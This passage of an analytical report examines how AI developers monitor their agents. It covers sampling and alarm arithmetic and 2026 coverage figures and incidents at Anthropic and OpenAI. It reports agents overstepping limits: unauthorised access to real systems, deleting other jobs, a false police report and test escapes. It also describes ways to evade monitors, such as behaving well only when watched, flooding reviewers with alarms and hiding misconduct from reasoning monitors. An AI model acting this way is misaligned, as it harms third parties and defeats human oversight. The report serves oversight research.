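| 1% | 10,000 | 209 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 84 | 1 in 445 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2.3 | 1 in 12 |

The 0.4% in the second row is the rate of Anthropic's classifier in March 2026, although few of its false alarms reach a person.

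The same monitor would look almost perfect in a test. Given 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions, it would raise 450 correct alarms and at most one or two false ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that common test scores reveal little about real use because misuse is far more frequent in a test set than in practice. It recommends deriving the permitted false alarm rate from the number of alarms that people can review. With five reviewers, the company can handle 240 alarms a day, so its monitor may flag no more than about 0.023% of harmless actions. Setting the monitor to flag fewer harmless actions will usually also make it miss more harmful ones.

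Some monitors raise too many false alarms to check, even at their strictest setting. Suppose a monitor rates actions from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.05% of the harmless ones. Even if the company flags only the tens, it gets 500 false alarms a day, twice what five people can check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this a saturation floor.

The figures so far assume that reviewers recognise every real alarm. If they recognise only 80%, nine catches become 7.2. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on when companies can rely on AI agents, shows how much can depend on reviewers' accuracy. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that had to go to a person by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

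More alarms can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends five actions a day to a person with one that sends 500. In its model, where reviewers tire, safety is highest when only some of the actions are sent, and sending more than that reduces safety. The paper applied the model to scored actions and had no human subjects, so it is better evidence that too many alarms reduce safety than for any particular number of alarms.

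### Reading a chosen 1%

Now suppose the company reads only the 10,000 actions on its high-stakes list. For the same money it can spend 100 times as much on each, and the detection rate rises to 99%. If the list captures eight of the ten harmful actions, the company catches

8 × 0.99 ≈ 7.9.

If decision drift leaves only five on the list, review catches 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5.0 of them. Reviewers read as carefully as before, and the company still reports a detection rate of 99%.

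The break-even point follows from setting the two methods equal. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that the list captures. Out of ten harmful actions, full coverage catches 10 × 0.90 and selective coverage catches 10 × *c* × 0.99. These are equal when

*c* = 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91.

The list must therefore capture about 91% of the harmful actions. Reviewing the listed actions more accurately hardly helps, because even perfect detection would only lower the requirement to 90%. The detection rate of the monitor that reads everything matters much more. If it detects only half of the harmful actions, a list that captures 51% is good enough.

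A list that captures eight harmful actions is below break-even, but it takes much less human time than full coverage. With the same 0.1% false alarm rate, it produces 10 false alarms and 18 alarms in all, which one person can check in three hours. Full coverage catches 1.1 more harmful actions a day but takes 165 more hours, or about 150 hours per extra catch. That time is wasted if the extra catches are mistaken $20 refunds, but well spent if one of them is the deletion of a customer database. When drift reduces the number of harmful actions the list captures to five, full coverage takes about 40 hours per extra catch.

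Reviewer fatigue also changes the break-even point. Under selective coverage, eight of the 18 alarms are real, so reviewers should take each alarm more seriously. Suppose they recognise 95% of the real ones, compared with 80% when they work through 1,009 alarms. The list then needs to include only (0.90 × 0.80) / (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 77% of the harmful actions. To know whether selective coverage would catch more harmful actions than full coverage, a company has to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its monitor's.

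### Reading a random sample

A company that does not trust any list can read actions at random. Suppose people read 2,000 of the million actions each day, which takes about four people at a minute per action. The share read, *p*, is 0.2%, and their detection rate, *d*, is 90%.

For any one harmful action, the chance that the sample includes it and the reader recognises it is *p* × *d*, here 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.18%. The chance that it escapes is 1 − *pd*. If an agent does the same harmful thing *n* times, the chance that every repetition escapes is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

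1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

| Repetitions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 500 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| About 1,660 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires *p* × *d* × *n* to be about 3. Doubling the sample halves the number of repetitions needed.

Sampling therefore suits harmful actions that an agent repeats many times, that each do little damage, and that the company can stop once it knows about them. The online shop's 50,000 mistaken refunds of $20 are a good example. At 137 a day, they never triggered the daily limit of $10,000. A 0.2% sample would have a 95% chance of catching one within about 12 days, when the shop would have lost about $33,000 of the eventual $1,000,000. If all 50,000 came in one day and people read the sample the next morning, they would find the problem after the shop had lost the full amount.

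Sampling is nearly useless for catching the deletion of the accountant's folder, because the agent deletes it only once and the company has a 0.18% chance of noticing. Even if each day's ten harmful actions are all different, the sample catches one only about every 56 days.

Veterinary scientists use the same kind of formula to judge whether a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies it to a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, with *p* as the share of animals infected, *d* as the sensitivity of the test and *n* as the number of animals tested. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a disease of deer, explains that if every test comes back negative, scientists conclude with a stated confidence that any infection is below a certain level, not that the disease is absent.

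If a day's sample of 2,000 actions contains nothing harmful, the company can conclude only that there were fewer than about 1,660 harmful actions that day. After 250 such days in a row, the limit falls to about seven a day. One clean week is too little evidence for a manager to report that the agents are safe.

Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher can help. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* recommends this for livestock, where some farms or age groups are more likely to carry an infection. Suppose the company splits its 2,000 readings equally between the 10,000 listed actions and the other 990,000. A harmful act on the list then has to occur only 32 times for a 95% chance of detection, while one off the list has to occur about 3,300 times, twice as many as before. The company gains if it knows where the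 risk is, and it still reads some of the unlisted actions.

The formula also assumes that each reading is an independent chance to catch the mistake. A reader who sees refunds without the delivery records may miss the same mistake every time, so reading more refunds won't help. If a reader always misses one kind of harm in ten, rather than one instance in ten, the chance of detection never rises above 90%, however often the agent repeats the harm.

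### Two readers in sequence

A company can also run a monitor that needs little computing power on everything, and a more demanding one only on what the first flags. It can then set a low threshold for flagging on the first monitor, because false alarms at that stage use computing power instead of people's time.

Suppose the cheap monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It passes on 9.5 harmful actions and about 20,000 harmless ones. The expensive monitor flags 95% of those harmful actions and 1% of those harmless ones, which leaves

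9.5 × 0.95 ≈ 9.0 harmful actions caught

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 false alarms.

The company catches nine harmful actions, as it did with one monitor, but needs four or five reviewers instead of 21. If the expensive monitor costs 50 times as much per action, using both costs 4% as much as having the expensive one read every action.

These savings depend on the second monitor correctly clearing the harmless actions that the first one flagged. Those 20,000 actions look suspicious, and if the second monitor flags 5% of them instead of 1%, it raises 1,000 false alarms and the company needs 21 reviewers again. The second monitor also never checks the harmful actions that the first one missed, so the pair can't catch more than 95% of harmful actions.

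A random sample of the unflagged actions shows how many those are. Suppose the expensive monitor also reads 1% of them, about 9,800 a day, and people confirm that five were harmful. Dividing by the share read and by the detection rate gives an estimate of everything the first monitor missed:

5 / (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 530.

With only five finds, the true number could plausibly be from 170 to 1,230, but any number in that range would mean that the company's cheap monitor was failing badly. If the cheap monitor works as assumed and misses one harmful action every two days, the sample will find one about every 210 days. The sample can therefore reveal that the monitor is missing many harmful actions, but it is poor at measuring how many are missed when there are few. OpenAI's sequence of monitors includes a random 5% sample of this kind.

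Random sampling is also hard to evade. Anyone who learns that the company holds payments over $500 can pay out $499. With a random sample, any action could be reviewed, whatever its amount, file type or time of day, unless somebody can predict which actions will be selected. But an outsider who needs only one harmful action to succeed may be satisfied with a 99% chance of escaping review.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. In one version, people check only the cases that an AI system flags. In the other, they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the simulated AI found fewer of the errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with the flags alone and 25 with both. The combined version did slightly worse, with 24, when human reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged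 to them. An ordinary review could still catch an error the AI had missed, but a flagged case got no second review. In the simulation, 80% of the flags pointed to real errors, compared with fewer than 1% of the alarms at the company with a single monitor, so it provides little evidence about alarm fatigue.

### How auditors choose what to check

Financial auditors have long had to judge a company's books without reading every entry. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies.

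Auditors start with materiality, the size an error must reach to matter. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to express this as an amount of money for the accounts as a whole, and to set lower amounts where smaller errors could matter, such as in deals that involve a conflict of interest. The auditor must revise the amounts if circumstances change.

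Because small errors can add up, under the standard the auditor also sets a "tolerable misstatement" for each account. This limit is below the overall threshold, low enough that undetected or uncorrected errors are unlikely to exceed the threshold in total. If $1,000,000 would be material for the online shop, its auditor might tolerate only $600,000 of error in refunds.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor examines every item for which the risk of sampling is unacceptable, such as one that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself, and samples from the rest. Every item in the sampled group must have a chance of selection. The auditor may take every hundredth item, but only from a random starting point, so that nobody can work out beforehand which items won't be examined.

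The auditor also has to project the errors in a sample onto the whole group. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds an overstatement of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the group. At the shop, an auditor who checked 100 of the 50,000 refunds and found all 100 mistaken, for a loss of $2,000, would project a total loss of $1,000,000.

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Where the consequences are too serious, the auditor has to examine all the data. It warns that even then the auditor can overlook an error in a document or use the wrong test. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books cannot reveal a debt missing from the books. To find missing sales, the auditor has to start from something else, such as shipping documents. A company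 looking for unlisted agents could likewise start from its bills for computing power instead of its agents' logs.

Auditors can use small samples because they accept error rates that would be disastrous for agents. When they test whether staff follow a control, such as getting a signature before a payment, 60 items without a failure can be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. But the company with ten harmful actions in a million has a rate of 0.001%. To show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher than that, it would have to read about 300,000 actions and find no harmful ones, even if its readers never missed any.

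An auditor also has an easier question to answer, which is whether the totals are roughly right. The company can correct a misstatement before it publishes the accounts, but adjusting a total can't restore a deleted database. The effort needed to read records has changed too. In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on audits that use software to analyse electronic data, according to a notice by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), which regulates US financial markets.

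### A record of every order

Stock-market regulators chose a complete record. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and then recovered (CNA, *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*). Regulators could not fully reconstruct what had happened, because each trading venue's records covered only part of the market. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks each order for shares or options from when a customer places it, through any exchanges it passes, to its execution or cancellation.

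FINRA (2026) uses the CAT to look for insider trading, front running (trading ahead of a customer's order) and spoofing (placing orders without meaning to complete them, to mislead others about demand). A sample would work poorly for this. Spoofing shows up in the pattern of a trader's orders and cancellations, often across several markets, and a random 1% of orders would lose most of that pattern. FINRA's earlier system did not include orders on exchanges, so staff had to collect and match those records separately.

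Complete coverage was slow to arrive and cost more than planned. The exchanges and FINRA reported full implementation only in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but there were 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated the running cost at $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. According to a March order by the SEC (2026), the operators cut that budget to $228 million in May 2025 and $188 million in November. The revised budget in Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) is $147 million, including $77.5 million for cloud hosting.

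These sums are large because the market generates so many events. In 2024 the CAT's cloud fees were $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events. At that price, the company could record its million actions a day for about $320 a year. A record of an agent's action is longer than a record of an order, but even at 100 times the price the company would pay about $32,000 a year, less than the salary of one reviewer.

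Regulators saved money partly by keeping and processing less. The operators no longer have to link every step in the life of options dealers' quotes, which have multiplied since 2017. They may also delete data after three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). In January 2026, after years of privacy complaints, the SEC also ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth and required those already on file to be deleted. The CAT still shows what happened in the market, but investigators have to look elsewhere to identify a customer. A company could similarly separate its agents' logs from people's identities, although the emails and documents in those logs may themselves identify people.

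Much of the trouble has been about who controls the CAT and who pays for it. FINRA complains that important decisions need 19 votes from the 28 voting members, and that as few as two groups of exchanges can block one. A federal appeals court struck down the 2023 funding order (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it with money from Congress, while collecting substantially the same information. It says that changes so far have helped cut the projected annual cost by more than $100 million. The SEC decided to keep the CAT after a full review, although Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, had called for abolishing it.

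Auditors and market regulators therefore largely agree about coverage. The auditor samples entries from books that are supposed to be complete, and the regulator keeps a complete record for programs and investigators to search, so neither has people read everything.

### Unequal harms, unknown rates and agents that notice

The arithmetic so far treats all harmful actions as equally bad. Suppose nine of the ten cost $100 each and the tenth costs $1,000,000. Full coverage at 90% detection prevents about $901,000 of harm on average, assuming every alarm comes in time. A list that captures only the expensive one prevents $990,000, although it captures only 10% of the harmful actions. The break-even point of 91% should therefore refer to the share of *harm* on the list, which a company can measure only if it can put a price on each action. An average is also a poor guide to losses that a company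 could not survive, because a monitor that stops nine out of ten such actions still lets one through.

Nobody knows the rates, either. If the monitor catches nine harmful actions in a day, there may have been ten, for a detection rate of 90%, or 30, for a detection rate of 30%. The company can plant harmful actions to measure detection, but the result applies only to real ones that resemble them. Reviewing a random sample is the better check, but it is slow. With a 0.2% sample, reviewers would find a missed action about every 26 days if the monitor missed 21 a day, and about every 18 months if it missed one a day. In the meantime, the company would have to choose between full and selective coverage when the break-even point could be 91% or 30%.

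These formulas also treat *p* and *d* as fixed, but agents and outsiders may respond to how the company watches them. An agent that can tell when someone is reading its work can behave well for those 2,000 actions, and the sample will then make all million look harmless. An attacker can set off so many false alarms that reviewers start to approve everything, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists as a known form of attack. The company can make it harder for an agent to behave well only when watched if it records every action and draws the sample afterwards, so that the agent has nothing to notice at the time. However, a review done afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

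## What AI developers' monitoring covered in 2026

Outsiders can do this arithmetic for a real company only if it publishes how many actions its agents take, how many of those a monitor reads and how many reach a person. Anthropic and OpenAI released some of these figures in 2026. Google DeepMind has proposed judging such monitoring by its coverage, detection and response time. Nearly all the published figures are the companies' own, and outsiders have checked few of them.

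Much of AI developers' monitoring is offline, meaning it takes place after an agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the usual arrangement, in which AI models flag suspicious transcripts and people decide how to respond. A transcript is the written record of a session, including the agent's instructions and the results of its actions.

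### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th of that month, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In an appendix on internal use, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the event separately from safeguards that block an action. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much of the company's internal traffic its two offline monitors read:

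| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent set-ups | The model's output only | All |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding-agent set-ups | Input and output | 25% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
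| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor with the widest coverage receives the least information about each case. If the online shop's coding agent wrote "this test is out of date, so I will change it", a monitor that reads only output would receive that sentence and the edit, but not the developer's instructions or the failing test. It would have to judge the edit almost entirely by the agent's own explanation.

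Despite its 25% figure, the monitor that also reads input processes roughly half of the text from agent set-ups at some point. This is probably because an agent's input at each step usually repeats much of what happened before, so a monitor that reads the fortieth tool call also reads a good part of the first 39.

How much a 0.2% sample can catch therefore depends on whether Anthropic samples whole sessions or single requests. Suppose agents misbehave in ten sessions of 100 requests each. If the company samples whole sessions, the sampling formula gives it a 2% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If it samples single requests, the chance of reading at least one request from those sessions is about 86%, because they contain 1,000 requests. But that request may come from before anything went wrong, and the monitor still has to recognise the harm.

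A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to Anthropic's researchers. In September, Anthropic published figures that show how small a share this is. Its offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see one in every one to two million.

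Because the number is so small, a case that the second stage wrongly dismisses is unlikely to get another look. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its staff made the same mistake, sometimes dismissing correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### One hundred per cent of one platform

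The September figures also include 100% coverage on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. Each of their actions had to pass an online monitor, an approval gate operated by a program, before it ran. Anthropic says the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

This is compatible with the 0.2% in the risk report. The 100% is for checks made before an action on one platform, while the 0.2% is for traffic read afterwards, which mostly comes from elsewhere. The figures also cover different months.

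The online monitor's accuracy is harder to assess. In March, Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary staff actions, nearly 200 times the share of actions that the internal monitor blocked for any reason in August. The internal monitor may be more accurate, or it may check only for more serious problems. The block rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a detection rate would help.

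Anthropic admits that its offline monitoring does not reach all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it. ai.rud.is notes that the company describes those weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the report. Anthropic does describe an incident in a part of the company that monitoring had missed. An employee there, whose AI use the company also did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of linked computers that held very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks. The subagents also ran unmonitored, and one deleted many computing jobs.

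Staff found out that a subagent had deleted jobs that weren't its own when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping permission checks. When it published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

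### The tests that monitoring left out

A company that monitors some workloads less than others is predicting where harm will occur. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both got this prediction wrong for cybersecurity tests.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, where the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts two days later, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

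Casar concludes that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests its systems would have caught these cases. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" fall in the 0.2% tier, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's account from the end of August is broadly consistent with this. The company writes that its monitoring work had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

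It is less clear whether the 0.2% tier also included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that was, according to ai.rud.is, the main reason for the higher rating. AISI ran the test itself 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. It reported the incident on 4 August. AISI can examine 122 runs of a single challenge far more closely than a company can examine tens of millions of transcripts a week.

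Developers had a reason to watch tests less closely than staff coding, because test environments are designed to be sealed off and hardly any action inside a sealed environment can hurt anyone. But Anthropic acknowledges that in the cases it disclosed in July it had relied largely on the environment's configuration, which was wrong. It also considers cybersecurity tests unusually likely to produce such behaviour. These tests reward a model for persistence in getting around obstacles, and companies run them many thousands of times, often with the model's usual cyber safeguards reduced. What models do in these tests is a reason to make monitoring them a high priority, even though the environment is meant to be sealed.

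Anthropic then made a second selection error while looking for the consequences of the first. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its initial search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed another set in which Claude also had access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest known case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, not the three months given in Casar's letter.

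Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first search had covered 0.03% as many. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate how many similar ones it might miss.

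Neither search had led Anthropic to the false report that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company discovered it on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of the larger search. That search looked mainly for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and a monitor looking for such access may miss a form that an agent should not have sent.

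On 9 October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action. The police report appears to be an example of one of them, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The others are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction on data, and using shortened web addresses to avoid a tool's limits. All of them came from tests or internal use of Claude. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Some involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic has notified.

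Since July, Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It has also added a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside partners to monitor continuously when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

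### OpenAI's four layers

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company used it across standard internal deployments. It evidently did not cover cybersecurity tests in the same way. OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face incident and described the expanded version on 29 October.

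The expanded system has four automated layers, each more expensive than the last. Diario TI gives the details:

- Layer 0 consists of probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
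- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code to check what happened.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person.

Layer 0 also passes on a random 5% of the traffic it does not flag, because OpenAI does not yet know whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. One version of Layer 2 looks for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an escape from a test environment, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

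What OpenAI covers and how quickly anyone hears about it are separate matters:

| Workload | What OpenAI monitors | When staff can receive alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Training of its most advanced models | Every run | At any hour |
| Tests of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Every test | Working hours |
| Internal use of Codex | All traffic | Alerts switched off |
| Models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most workloads | Working hours |

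OpenAI's top-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. But there are too many false alarms to keep alerts on around the clock for every workload, so OpenAI does this only for its most advanced training. It monitors all internal Codex traffic but has no live alerts on it, so a flag can help an investigator later but won't prompt anyone to stop an agent while it is working. At the end of October, OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would halt an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

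When a training sample sets off a monitor, OpenAI neither changes the reward nor removes the sample, because a model that earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has observed this in earlier research. Anthropic had the same concern when it built its real-time program for training environments, and modified the program to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

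A different version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive alerts, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers tool use through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, another interface that lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. The monitors may have less context when OpenAI has promised not to keep any of a customer's data.

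On 18 November, OpenAI said it monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most settings" could cover nearly all of the company's traffic or little of it, because settings vary widely in size. The claim about internal tool use is more helpful, since an outsider could disprove it by finding one unmonitored internal deployment that uses tools.

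OpenAI has published less about how many harmful actions the monitors detect. It tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, and reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two other versions, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, the October post contains no detection rates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would catch more by reading everything with its current monitors or by reading less with better ones.

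### A replay of the July incident

OpenAI published the result of one test, in which it replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sealed environment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

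OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself, and no independent check of it has appeared. It also expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. The expanded monitoring should therefore do well on that incident, and one its designers had not seen would be a harder test.

The replay was run with the monitors switched on, so it provides evidence about detection but little about coverage. It cannot show whether another workload now lacks monitors, as the July tests did.

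The 30 hours would also have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. According to Diario TI, alerts from tests do not wake anyone at night. If agents escaped from a test on a Friday afternoon and the alert came at 6 p.m., it might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. OpenAI may make exceptions for an alert this serious, but the replay measured only how fast the monitors worked, not how fast people would have responded.

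The training run of September 2026, in which a model reached the live internet, is better evidence in this respect because it was a real incident and a person began reviewing it minutes after the alert. But it happened in the only kind of workload whose alerts can reach staff at any hour. A similar escape during ordinary Codex use, where alerts are off, would be a harder test of the system.

### How an outsider can check a coverage claim

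In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that evaluators inside AI companies check whether monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. For this check, an evaluator needs evidence that does not come from the monitors, because a monitor has no record of traffic that never reached it.

One way to find out how much a monitor missed is to compare its log with an independent count of requests. Every request to an AI model uses computing power, so server records or bills show how many requests there were. If a company's servers handled 1,250,000 requests in a day and its monitor logged 1,000,000, the monitor missed a fifth of them. The evaluator would then know that some department was running agents outside the system, but not which one. Anthropic's first search for incidents lacked such a count. It started from the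 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and that belief was wrong.

Network logs are more useful for finding out where the gap is. An evaluator can try to match each outgoing connection from a supposedly sealed environment to a transcript that explains it. A connection without a transcript points to an unmonitored agent, while one that contradicts its transcript may point to an agent that misunderstood or misreported what it did. Casar had asked Anthropic for evidence beyond transcripts because of the second possibility. In one of the July cases, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but persuaded itself it was in a simulation. Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning would have read that the action was harmless. Network logs, like a monitored gateway, don't cover what an agent does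 inside its own machine.

An evaluator can also plant test events, harmless actions that any working monitor should flag, and see which of them raise an alarm. Suppose a company claims to monitor everything but in fact misses a tenth of its traffic. If the evaluator plants 30 events at random, the chance that all 30 happen to land in monitored traffic is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%,

so the test will reveal the gap 96% of the time. A gap of 1% needs about 300 events for similar confidence. An event that raises no alarm could mean that the monitor never received it or that it read the event and saw nothing wrong. The evaluator can tell these apart by including a unique code in each event and searching for it in the monitor's log.

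Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they flagged, so anyone who checked that record would have seen no alarms and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. A planted event, such as a forbidden request sent through a contractor's account, could have exposed the problem in the first week.

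Anthropic had kept transcripts of the exchanges, however, and could search them afterwards. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Searching the stored transcripts made up for some of what the filters had missed, but it happened eleven months late.

Planted events work only if the evaluator puts them in places drawn at random from the independent count, which is a good reason to make the count first. If company staff choose the workloads, they will choose from the ones they know about, and the test will miss any department they have forgotten.

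### Evaluators on the inside

Outsiders cannot do any of this from a company's published reports. They need access to servers, logs and staff, and the most practical way to get that access is to work inside the company for a time.

In February and March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's agents, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. He disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR (2026). He also found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to ai.rud.is.

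METR was not especially alarmed by this, because the monitors had not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them as they would an AI model's written reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. This argument depends on models writing their plans where a monitor can read them, which may become less reliable. OpenAI reports that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

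Outside testers also examined OpenAI's monitoring system over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that about a tenth of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unread between May and July. Readers could not have learned this from OpenAI's published figures.

A later METR review of Anthropic, from October 2026, was much smaller. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assesses the company's argument that misalignment was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only a report can find weak reasoning in it but cannot check whether a monitor really read 25% of the tool calls. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR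 questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. That verdict concerns Anthropic's overall argument and does not confirm the rates in the monitoring table.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, although readers would not have known about the review if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms next time.

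## Defence in depth and the demand for completeness

Both Anthropic and OpenAI left some of their agents' work unmonitored in 2026, and even complete monitoring would miss some harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that "monitors may miss misbehavior", but the company answers that monitoring is only one of several safeguards. If the monitor misses a harmful action, the action may still fail because the agent has no access to what it would damage. Engineers call this defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If it works, a company can tolerate gaps in its monitoring.

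### Five levels in a nuclear plant

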